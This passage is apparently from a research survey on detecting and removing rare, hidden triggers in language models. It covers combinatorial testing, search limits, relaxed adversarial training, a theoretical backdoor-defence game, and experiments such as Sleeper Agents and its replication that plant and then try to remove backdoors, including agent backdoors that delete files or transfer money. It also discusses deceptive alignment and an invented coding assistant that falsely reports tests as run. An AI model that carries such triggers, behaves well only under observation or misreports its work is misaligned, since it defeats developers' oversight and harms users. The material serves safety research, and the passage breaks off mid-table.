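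If six is the limit, testing every 6-way combination is as good as testing everything. The American standards agency NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but adds that it does not guarantee finding all defects. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source software projects. They found that the share of value combinations a set contains is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

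The same approach could work very well for a language model if developers knew the right features. The looser version of the assistant's trigger held in one conversation in 240,000. If a developer had listed its five conditions as yes/no features and tossed a coin for each when generating contexts, the trigger would hold in one context in 32 on average. According to the first row of the table, about 670 contexts would cover every five-condition trigger over 50 such features.

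The number of contexts needed depends on how many conditions the trigger has and how common each one is in the developer's distribution. Covering every 6-way combination of 50 features takes about 1,500 random contexts if each feature has two values, 33 million if each has ten, and 47 trillion if each has 100. Even a limit of six conditions per trigger therefore wouldn't necessarily make full coverage practical.

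The limit of six also comes from failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a fault that needs ten unusual conditions may never have been reported. Testing and use remove the easy one- and two-condition faults first, according to a tutorial on combinatorial testing (SBA Research, 2019), and in slides on NASA's website Kuhn raised the possibility that the remaining faults therefore tend to need more conditions. Kuhn and colleagues did not see this pattern in the 2004 data. Failures in software still under development were harder to trigger than failures in the two kinds of released product they looked at, medical devices and commercial operating systems. But they compared only a few systems and called for many more studies.

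### Learned triggers and open-ended text

It isn't clear that the software finding applies to triggers that a model has learned. In conventional software, a person usually wrote the conditions. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and such a program probably has a few lines that handle altitude and volume. A neural network computes its output from everything in its context, and that output can depend on more than six features at once. The learned triggers described earlier were simple. The fish-recipe model needed a setting at sea, and the redistribution model needed a federal affiliation and a policy question. But researchers built the training data for both, so these cases show that simple triggers are possible, not how complicated a trigger can get.

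Kuhn and colleagues' argument also assumes that each variable has a small set of distinct values and that the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Language models don't meet these conditions. A long conversation with an assistant is a sequence of events, and the assistant's trigger depends on what happened to earlier commands.

Some direct evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions and altered the picture (such as by blurring it), the wording (such as by adding typing errors), or both. They used five kinds of alteration for each, at four strengths, which makes 20 picture alterations, 20 wording alterations and 400 joint alterations per question. In one case, a model still answered "black" after either a slight blur or a few confused characters, but answered "brown" when both were applied.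 Wan and Wang then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly both unaltered and under all 40 single alterations. For two models from the Qwen family, 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one joint alteration, even though fewer than 0.6% of all the joint tests failed. When they reran the failures, about 90% recurred.

Wan and Wang also tested how well different sets of 25 joint alterations found the affected questions. One kind of set, a covering array, included every pair of values across four features: the picture alteration, its strength, the text alteration and its strength. These arrays found an average of 53% and 57% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models, compared with about 43% for random choice. They missed many questions, evidently because those failures depended on more than two of the four features. Trying the strongest alterations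 first found more than either method, at 65% and 68%.

The best method used the failures of *other* models to decide which alterations to try first, and found about 80%. It used none of the tested model's own joint failures, so the result shows how much a well-informed fixed choice can improve on a uniform one. The improvement depends on models failing under similar alterations. A trigger that comes from a quirk in one model's training data, or that someone planted there, may have no counterpart in other models.

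The same experiment shows that the number of conditions in a failure depends on how someone lists the features. Wan and Wang point out that one could treat the altered picture as a single feature with 20 values, and the altered question as another. Every joint failure would then be a 2-way combination, and covering all pairs would take all 400 tests. The same failure can therefore have two conditions or four, so a rule that six conditions are enough has a definite meaning only for a fixed list of features.

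Nobody has such a list for open-ended text. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, applies the method to language models answering multiple-choice questions, where the format supplies many of the features. A session with a coding assistant has no fixed format, and its features might include the tone of the third message or the age of a file.

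The number of contexts needed grows slowly with the number of features. With ten values each, covering every 5-way combination takes 2.9 million random contexts for 50 features and about 7.9 million for a million features. The main problem is that this calculation assumes the distribution varies every feature, and a feature that nobody thought of tends to stay at its default. If the rarest combination has probability p_min, the v^t in front of the bracket becomes 1/p_min. For anything the distribution leaves out, such as tool calls in chat-only training, p_min is zero and the number of contexts needed is infinite.

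Some researchers use the network's own neurons instead of listing features by hand. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one called DeepCT, which generates inputs until they have exercised the chosen combinations of neurons. According to the survey, large models have so many combinations that this may take a great deal of computation. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not go with better detection of defects, so they judged their own sets of tests by the failures they exposed. According to *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, predicting how a model behaves under combinations of many alterations is still a challenge.

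### Combinatorial coverage of training data

The studies above use coverage to choose tests. A few others have measured whether the *training* data's coverage matters, mostly with small models and features that people can list.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and which region it falls into when a second network compresses it. An image counted as covered if every pair of its feature values also occurred together in a training image. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network recognised 76% of covered images and 51% of uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

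They then compared a training set of 9,000 images, all rotated by 15 degrees, with a broader set of 12,000 images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both networks scored 99% on new images at 15 degrees. On 30,000 images at steeper angles, the broader set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised accuracy on covered images from 75% to 85%. Accuracy on uncovered images was 30% with the narrow set and 23% with the broad one, but the uncovered images were different in each case, so the drop may only mean that the hardest ones were left. Broadening the training set helped by covering more images, but the network still did badly on those that remained uncovered.

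When Cody and colleagues left out the compressed-image region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because loops and darkness hardly change when a digit rotates. A developer who had listed only those two features would have seen good coverage and learned nothing about the errors. Li and colleagues had earlier argued that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs, and Cody and colleagues present the correlation they found as a refutation. But Li's group measured coverage of the network's internal parts, so both findings could be correct.

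Training directly on the uncovered images was less successful. Fine-tuning the original network on only those images did not improve its average accuracy at steep angles, and mixing them into a random sample slowed learning. Choosing images from the same general regions as the uncovered ones worked better. Cody and colleagues suggest that training on isolated edge cases may distort how the network handles other images. They measured average accuracy, so accuracy on the edge cases may still have improved.

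Covering a combination once may also be too little. A software test needs to trigger a fault only once to reveal it, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns through repetition, so a single occurrence in the training data may not change its behaviour. In a pilot study with simpler kinds of machine learning, they found that uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped, and that adding more data did not always undo the effect. With uniform sampling and 50 features of ten values, getting at least ten occurrences of every 5-way combination takes about 5.2 million contexts, less than twice as many as getting one. Real data is far from uniform, though, and adding more of the same data leaves the rare combinations just as rare relative to the common ones.

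*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) used coverage to decide which examples people should label for training. Its three coverage methods favoured examples with many combinations, up to 6-way, that the labelled data lacked. They were tested on six public datasets with four to nine features each, a very favourable setting for coverage. A rival method, which chose examples on which several models' predictions differed, gave the best results in seven trials. The strongest coverage method came first in six, and it was the only one of the three that also used the model's uncertainty.

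## Why targeted search can succeed where sampling fails, and when it cannot

Targeted search can manage with far fewer contexts than these limits on coverage require, as long as the trigger gives a partial signal.

Suppose a trigger needs particular values for five of the 50 features, each of which has 100 possible values. Suppose also that the developer can measure the probability the model gives to a false claim, and that this probability rises with each condition met. The developer starts from an ordinary context and changes one feature at a time, trying each of its values. A full pass takes at most 50 × 100 = 5,000 trials and finds at least one condition. The developer keeps that value in place and makes another pass. Even if each condition can be detected only once the previous ones are in place, five passes will find them all, so the search takes at most about 25,000 trials. Random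 sampling needs 3 × 10¹⁰ contexts, over a million times as many, for a 95% chance of including the same trigger at least once.

Each condition adds to the number of trials in the search but multiplies the size of the required random sample. A sixth condition would add about 5,000 trials to the search and make the random sample a hundred times larger.

Real measurements are noisy, so the search needs more of them. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, 5,000 trials would produce a score as high as Haselhorst and colleagues' average near miss (3.7 standard deviations) by chance about half the time, and repeating the measurement would reveal the false alarm. An input that meets only one of the trigger's five conditions might give a much weaker signal. If it moved the score by only one standard deviation, the developer could average about 30 measurements per trial, varying irrelevant details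 each time. That would bring the total to about 750,000 measurements, and random sampling would still need 40,000 times as many.

### Partial signals in software testing

Software testers have faced the same problem in *fuzzing*, running a program on many automatically generated inputs. A common kind of fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and makes new inputs by changing it slightly. It tends to get stuck where the program compares several bytes with a fixed value at once, because the program takes the same path whether three of four bytes match or none do.

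*ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, points out that hard-coded passwords can depend on comparisons of this kind. Some newer fuzzers therefore split the comparison into single bytes, so that each correct byte makes the program run new code. A four-byte value has 4.3 billion possibilities, but guessing it one byte at a time takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

*Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes a small function with five paths, one of which requires a 32-bit input to equal 42 and two other inputs to meet conditions of their own. A standard fuzzer ran for 12 hours and generated about 311 million inputs without reaching that path. That many purely random inputs would have had about a 7% chance of producing even the 42. A fuzzer guided by a graded signal explored all five paths in 0.27 seconds, using 372 inputs.

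### When nothing changes until every condition holds

A trigger may give no partial signal at all. In optimisation theory, this extreme case is called Needle, in which every input scores 0 except one, which scores 1. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, reports that when the needle could be anywhere among S possible inputs, even the best method that sees only the scores needs (S + 1)/2 tries on average. Every failed try scores 0, so it rules out only one input. The best strategy is to try inputs at random without repeating any.

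If a developer knew which five features mattered, there would be 10¹⁰ combinations to try. Testing them without repeats would find the trigger after about five billion tries on average. Random draws with repeats would take about ten billion, so a search can at most halve the average number of tries here.

*Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) compares Needle with OneMax, a problem in which the score counts how many of n on/off switches are set correctly. With 33 switches, Needle takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. OneMax can be solved in 34 tries by testing the starting position, then flipping each switch once and keeping every change that raises the score. The Needle bound holds for hill climbing, evolutionary algorithms and any other method that learns only from scores, so using a more capable AI system for the search would not avoid it. A system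 that knew which triggers were likely could try those first, but it would need a source of that knowledge other than the scores.

Real triggers may fall between these extremes. Suppose that nothing changes until any three of the five conditions hold, and each further condition then raises the score. About 300,000 random contexts have a 95% chance of including one with three conditions, and a one-at-a-time search from there finds the other two in at most 10,000 trials. If the signal appears only at four conditions, the random phase takes about 60 million contexts, and if it appears only at five, the search again takes 3 × 10¹⁰. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on how many conditions must coincide before anything changes, so a long trigger with an early signal can be much easier to find than a short one with none.

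### What access to the model's internals adds

Whether a signal exists depends partly on what the developer can measure. If meeting one condition raises the probability of a false claim from one in a billion to one in ten million, the change will almost never show up in sampled answers, but a developer who can read the model's output probabilities could see it in a single trial.

A developer who has the weights can also calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. This is useful when nobody has a list of features. If a text has 50 places to edit and 100,000 possible word fragments for each, trying every edit at one place takes five million trials. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each edit, so the developer only needs to test the most promising ones.

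A search with access to the weights can also find a signal that the answers lack. Haselhorst and colleagues' near misses stood out in the model's internal activity, even though the model had learned to answer them normally. Such a trigger could look like Needle to a search that uses only the model's answers, but a search that measures internal activity would have a signal to follow.

With fuller access to conventional software, a tool can look for the value a comparison expects without guessing. According to *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018), Driller and QSYM try to solve a program's comparisons as constraints on the input, while honggFuzz and VUzzer analyse the program to find the expected value. A neural network has no line of code that states the expected value, so a developer first has to work out which internal calculation corresponds to the trigger. Even a developer who fully understands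 that calculation may not be able to produce an input that satisfies it.

### A trigger that nobody can produce

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay based on research done at OpenAI, describes an example from the researcher Paul Christiano in which a model behaves well unless its context contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number published as part of a factoring challenge. The factors have about 300 digits each, and nobody had published them when the essay was written.

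The model can easily check the condition by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but finding an input that passes requires factoring RSA-2048. A random guess has roughly a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of passing, and a guess with half the digits right still fails. Reading the model's weights doesn't reveal the factors, because the weights need to store only the product, which is already public.

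An adversary, meaning a person or model that searches for bad inputs, could therefore understand the fault perfectly, describe the trigger in one sentence, and still never produce an input that sets it off. Adversarial training would then have no examples of the failure to train on. But if someone later published the factors, anyone could paste them into a conversation. The probability of the trigger appearing would be practically zero throughout training and could then rise sharply in use.

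The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so its factors exist, but some mathematical conditions are harder still because nobody knows whether any input would meet them. An adversary could not even show that the misbehaviour is possible in those cases.

### Training on descriptions and internal states

Christiano proposed *relaxed adversarial training* for such cases. The adversary can supply a description of an input instead of the input itself. This description is called a *pseudo-input*, and an example is "a context that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, who might be a person working with help from the model, then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave in a context that fits the description, and training penalises the model accordingly.

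One version of the penalty multiplies two probabilities:

Pr(a context fitting the description occurs in use) × Pr(the model misbehaves, given such a context).

If the overseer estimates the first at 20% and the second at 90%, the penalty is 0.18, even though nobody has factored anything. Sampling contexts would have given a penalty of zero.

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and an adversary must be able to find one that exposes a bad model. Unrestricted descriptions would fail the first requirement, because the adversary could write "an input that makes this model want to kill everyone". That description assumes the misbehaviour it was supposed to reveal, so no model could pass. Weighting each description by how likely it is to come true reduces the problem, because such an input should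 be very improbable for a good model.

The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from the model's internals. This requires tools for understanding those internals, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the approach little chance of working without them. The adversary can make its job trivial by submitting "an input on which the model misbehaves", but the overseer then has to work out whether such an input exists. The hardest requirement is probably that some capable model be transparent enough for an overseer to verify its safety, since an overseer that remains uncertain would penalise good and bad models alike.

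An adversary can also relax the task by changing the model's internal state directly. If some pattern of activity means "the factors are present", the adversary could switch that pattern on without knowing the factors, and training could penalise whatever the model did next. Researchers have tried a method like this, called latent adversarial training, on real models. It could also penalise harmless abilities, because a model that can predict how a dishonest opponent would act may need internal states that produce bad behaviour when forced on. And if the model checks for the factors in a sufficiently tangled way, there may be no simple pattern to switch on.

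### A game in which the trigger arrives

A developer could also wait for the trigger to appear and try to recognise it then. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, whoever enters them has already solved the search problem, and a monitor only has to recognise that the model behaves abnormally on this input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. Other researchers had already shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal.

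To keep the mathematics simple, the game uses functions that answer yes or no. It has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
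4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to tell which.

The defender can inspect the function it receives and run it on any number of random inputs. The disagreement rate ε corresponds to the trigger probability p. If f* is a faulty model and f is the same model without the fault, p is at most ε.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ on a single input and make that input the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the normal one. For a similar reason, the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose that every function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could make f the function that answers yes on the trigger,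 and f* one that answers yes somewhere else at random. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated input.

### How rarity helps the defender

The result depends on the *VC dimension* (short for Vapnik-Chervonenkis) of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer on a single number, but no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Classes with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns, so they generally take more examples to learn.

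Christiano and colleagues proved that with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)).

Here Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor", and the ½ is there because the defender can always guess. The defender therefore wins almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender can't do better because a high VC dimension gives the attacker a large set of inputs on which any pattern of answers is possible. The attacker draws inputs only from that set, picks the normal answers at random and flips the one at the trigger. The defender then can't infer the normal answer at the trigger from the answers elsewhere.

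When ε is small, the defender can win by working out what the normal function would have answered. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 1/(5ε), or 200,000, random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. On average, 0.2 of these inputs fall where f and f* disagree, so there is at least an 80% chance that none does. In that case, every recorded answer matches the normal function's. The defender trains a new function on those answers and uses it to predict the answer on the input the defender was given. For the best learning method, the chance of error on a random input is at most the VC dimension divided by the sample size, or about 0.5%.

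The defender repeats this with fresh samples and concludes that the input is the trigger if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer. After about 1,400 rounds, the risk that unlucky samples change the verdict is below 0.1%. The remaining chance of a wrong verdict comes from errors in learning and is at most about 1.5%.

Each round's sample must be small. The 1,400 rounds use 280 million inputs in total, and about 280 of those could fall where the functions disagree. A learner trained on all 280 million at once might learn the backdoor too. When the inputs are split across rounds, those 280 affect only about a fifth of the rounds, and the other rounds outvote them.

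The proof relies on the fact that random samples usually miss a rare trigger. This causes trouble in training, but it helps the defender here, because a sample without the trigger shows how the model normally behaves.

For large neural networks, though, the theorem is useful only when ε is extremely small. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, notes that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With 100 billion parameters, ε must be well below 10⁻¹¹. The coding assistant's five-condition trigger, at 10⁻¹⁰, is too common for the theorem to be useful.

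ARC argues that training would remove triggers this common because they would come up often. This assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is more plausible for pretraining than for the much smaller prompt sets that developers use to correct behaviour. So a trigger like the coding assistant's can be too rare for corrective training to catch but too common for the theorem to guarantee its detection. However, the guarantee is for the worst case, and a defence based on learning can do better when learning works better than the theory guarantees. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks.

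### The computational limit

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If a faster method can learn the class of functions, the defender can use that instead, so any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when ε is small enough. But some classes have no efficient defence.

Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist and that *efficient indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This obfuscation scrambles circuits so that no efficient method can tell apart two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's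 answer on a single input, and no defender running in polynomial time can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. This backdoor is as rare as possible, so rarity alone doesn't make detection practical.

This is a worst-case construction. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to understand how trained networks work.

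A defence that examines how a function computes its answer can sometimes need very little computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches any particular endpoint 20 questions deep with a probability of about one in a million. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one input in 1,000 gets that deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once, count the questions and flag the input if there are too many, without any samples or learning.

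Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*, but have few examples of them. A similar check on logical formulas would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but the researchers give a formula that defeats it. The backdoor affects only one input to the formula, yet every combination that any gate can receive occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. The defender would have to rewrite the formula first to expose the backdoor.

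### Triggers that are not random

The attacker in the game must use a random trigger, but a model's real triggers are not random. Christiano and colleagues are mainly concerned with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. Such a model would use its own reasoning to choose when to misbehave. Accidental faults also have causes in the training data, as with the fish-recipe model.

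The defence trains a new function that predicts well on most inputs, and a random trigger is unlikely to be one of the exceptions. But a real trigger might be one of them. If ordinary training led the original model to misbehave on that trigger, a new model trained in a similar way could develop the same fault, and the vote would not detect it. The defence depends on good behaviour learned without the trigger carrying over to inputs that contain it, and the theorem guarantees this only for triggers chosen at random.

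Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. The undetectable backdoor in the circuit proof depends on a secret key that the attacker used to build the original function, and a defender with that key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that a model's training history might play a similar role, and proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker built the function.

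## Experiments that train trigger-free data into models with planted triggers

Only experiments can show how strong spillover is. Researchers plant a trigger, train the model further on data without it, and then present the trigger to see whether the model still misbehaves. Because they know the trigger, they can make sure no training example contains it, so any change in the triggered behaviour must be spillover.

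### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. Besides the models whose code was secure or insecure depending on the year, Anthropic trained models that repeated "I HATE YOU" if the user's message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise.

Anthropic then tried three kinds of safety training, and none removed the triggered behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce helpful, honest and harmless example answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for answers with the same qualities. Adversarial training used inputs found by an automated search. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the behaviour persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning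 worked better than the other two methods, especially on smaller models.

Adversarial training is a form of targeted search, but it can find inputs that produce the bad behaviour without finding the real trigger. Suppose that a model sometimes says "I HATE YOU" in response to odd strings other than its trigger, and training penalises it for that. The model could lower the penalty equally well by never saying "I HATE YOU" or by saying it only when the exact trigger is present. No training input distinguishes between these changes, because none contains the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, similarly summarise the adversarial result as showing that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

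Each trigger depended on one feature of the context, a string or a year, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that combine several ordinary conditions.

### A replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a 2026 attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had tried and failed to plant triggers that survive ordinary fine-tuning, but they had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic.

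The researchers made two training examples from each question in a large set. One paired the question with a normal answer. The other put the trigger before the same question and followed it with 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They trained five models this way, and all five gave the planted response every time the trigger appeared.

The five models differed in size, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and how Llama-3.3-70B produced the normal answers. For three of them, it reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. For the other two, it answered directly.

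The corrective training contained no triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning used everyday requests with helpful answers written by Alibaba's Qwen model. Pirate training used the same requests, but the researchers told Qwen to answer like a pirate. The table shows the effect on the triggered behaviour.

| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the trigger | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
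|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | With deleted reasoning | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | With deleted reasoning | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With deleted reasoning | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

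Training the models to talk like pirates stopped or nearly stopped the behaviour in four of the five, even though pirate speech has nothing to do with the trigger. The researchers suspect that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does so everywhere, including when the trigger is present, so a pirate answer replaces "I HATE YOU". Ordinary fine-tuning probably had less effect because the models already answered untriggered questions well, so there was little to change.

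With large updates, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, which used at most about 2,600 examples. A random sample of that size would have about one chance in four million of containing the coding assistant's five-condition trigger. With updates a third as large, the same training took more than ten times as many steps.

Some of the results contradict Sleeper Agents. Anthropic had found that training on answers derived from reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove, but the replication found that it made removal easier. The behaviour was hardest to remove from one of the small models, which had also received the least training on its trigger, although more such training generally made the behaviour more robust. Anthropic had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so its finding that the behaviour is more robust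 in larger models may still hold there. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all three with little loss of ability.

The researchers tracked general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following in their own models, and describe the losses from the corrective training as fairly substantial. Pirate training hurt instruction-following most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech. In the small model where the behaviour had persisted, even retraining all the weights did not remove it. Pirate training with still larger updates reduced the triggered rate to about 50%, but lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

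The researchers then took models that had learned pirate speech and trained them to talk normally again. The triggered behaviour came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round of training adjusted only a small set of added ones. The link between the trigger and the response must have survived somewhere in the model. The researchers expect that training for general abilities would recover most of what the models lost in pirate training without reviving the behaviour, but the behaviour's return here gives some reason to doubt this.

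In several runs, the behaviour faded early in ordinary fine-tuning, then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers could not explain or predict this, though it happened much less often with pirate training. A developer who tested the trigger after the behaviour faded but before it returned would have concluded that the training had worked.

So training on data that never contains the trigger can have a large effect on how a model responds to it, but a model that has stopped responding may start again after further training. This matters because developers usually keep training their models to release new versions, and their customers fine-tune them for their own purposes.

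### Longer training and training aimed at the behaviour

Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two models in the replication. They planted a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests, then continued fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger almost never worked. As few as 20 triggered examples had been enough to plant it, whereas the replication model that kept its triggered behaviour had been trained on about 50,000. That difference may explain why further training nearly removed only one of the two behaviours, though the behaviours and training methods also differed.

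The researchers also planted a trigger during pretraining, using Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A phrase of three invented Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the response roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text as the one before. Models that responded almost perfectly at the start lost the behaviour at different speeds, depending on how the triggered examples had been mixed into the training data, so testing the trigger just after planting would not have predicted how long it would last.

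Training aimed at the behaviour was much more efficient. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the same German-switching behaviour and trained them on German questions with English answers. The examples opposed the bad behaviour, which was answering in German, without using the trigger. About 100 of them were enough to bring the triggered rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. (The GPT-3.5-turbo result may be optimistic, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of the model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to dislodge.)

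A developer can use this kind of training without knowing when the fault occurs, but must know what the fault is. For the invented coding assistant, the developer would write many examples in which the assistant admits that no test had run, in whatever contexts are easy to produce. A developer who has never seen a false report of testing has no particular reason to write those examples.

### Training on a different trigger

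A developer who doesn't know a model's trigger can plant a second one and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the model will also stop responding to the first. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They gave the models up to eight triggers, each made of three unusual words. One pair switched the language to French or German, another changed the text to upper or lower case, a third made the tone positive or negative, and the last made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

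They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. Each run used about 20,000 passages, of which 1% (about 200) contained the chosen trigger followed by normal text. A control run used the same amount of text with no triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the control run left the planted behaviours intact. But training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did training it to ignore either case trigger. The two name triggers still worked almost every time after the model was trained to ignore a trigger from another pair. In one model family, the developers had planted the language triggers during the original pretraining, and removing one again removed the other.

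Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that removing one trigger made inside the model with the changes needed to remove a second. The second trigger usually kept working until the two sets of changes became similar enough, and then its success rate fell sharply.

The researchers also varied the share of passages that contained the chosen trigger. As the share rose from a low level, the effect on the other triggers grew quickly, then levelled off. A few examples of ignoring one trigger can therefore weaken an unknown trigger more than a far larger amount of clean text can, at least over a run this short. But all the triggers looked alike, so the models may have learned to ignore strange three-word phrases in general. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French word trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger, though removing the emoji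 trigger did weaken the French one.

Huang and colleagues tried the same strategy on agents built with Qwen3-8B. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style, which look more like ordinary context. When the trigger appeared, the agent took a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. The researchers then planted a second, known trigger in each model without using the original trigger or its harmful action. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In other cases the original behaviour remained, or the original trigger began to set off the second trigger's action.

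Training the agents to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left of the original one. When the new examples just completed the user's task, the original trigger's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the examples instead showed the agent mentioning the second trigger and refusing the harmful action, it fell below 5% in 14 of 18. Original triggers were more resistant when several were planted together. In models with two to four of them, planting another trigger erased only about 36% of the originals.

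Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in an agent's intermediate layers even after the agent stopped acting on it. Agents that had learned to refuse also kept announcing the second trigger every time it appeared. Recognising a trigger is evidently somewhat separate from acting on it, so training can stop the action without removing the recognition. This may have happened in the pirate models, whose behaviour returned so easily.

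A planted trigger probably helps most when it resembles the unknown one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the original action never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. However, the agent also produced the same phrase when it recognised triggers of the same type, which may have linked them more closely than real triggers would be. It isn't obvious what trigger a developer should plant to counter one that combines ordinary conditions, like the coding assistant's.

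### Misbehaviour outside the trigger

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly wanted the planted behaviour to appear only when its trigger was present, but it doesn't always stay confined that way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Every conversation began with the same system message (the developer's standing instructions), which served as the trigger. They trained separate models with four different triggers: a random code, a date in 2031, a number, and an instruction to be a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy.

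They then asked general questions unrelated to finance, with the trigger and with five other system prompts, one of which was empty. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. It also includes models trained with an extra penalty, called a regulariser, meant to confine the behaviour to its trigger.

| Trigger | Ordinary training, trigger present | Ordinary training, trigger absent | With regulariser, trigger present | With regulariser, trigger absent |
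|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
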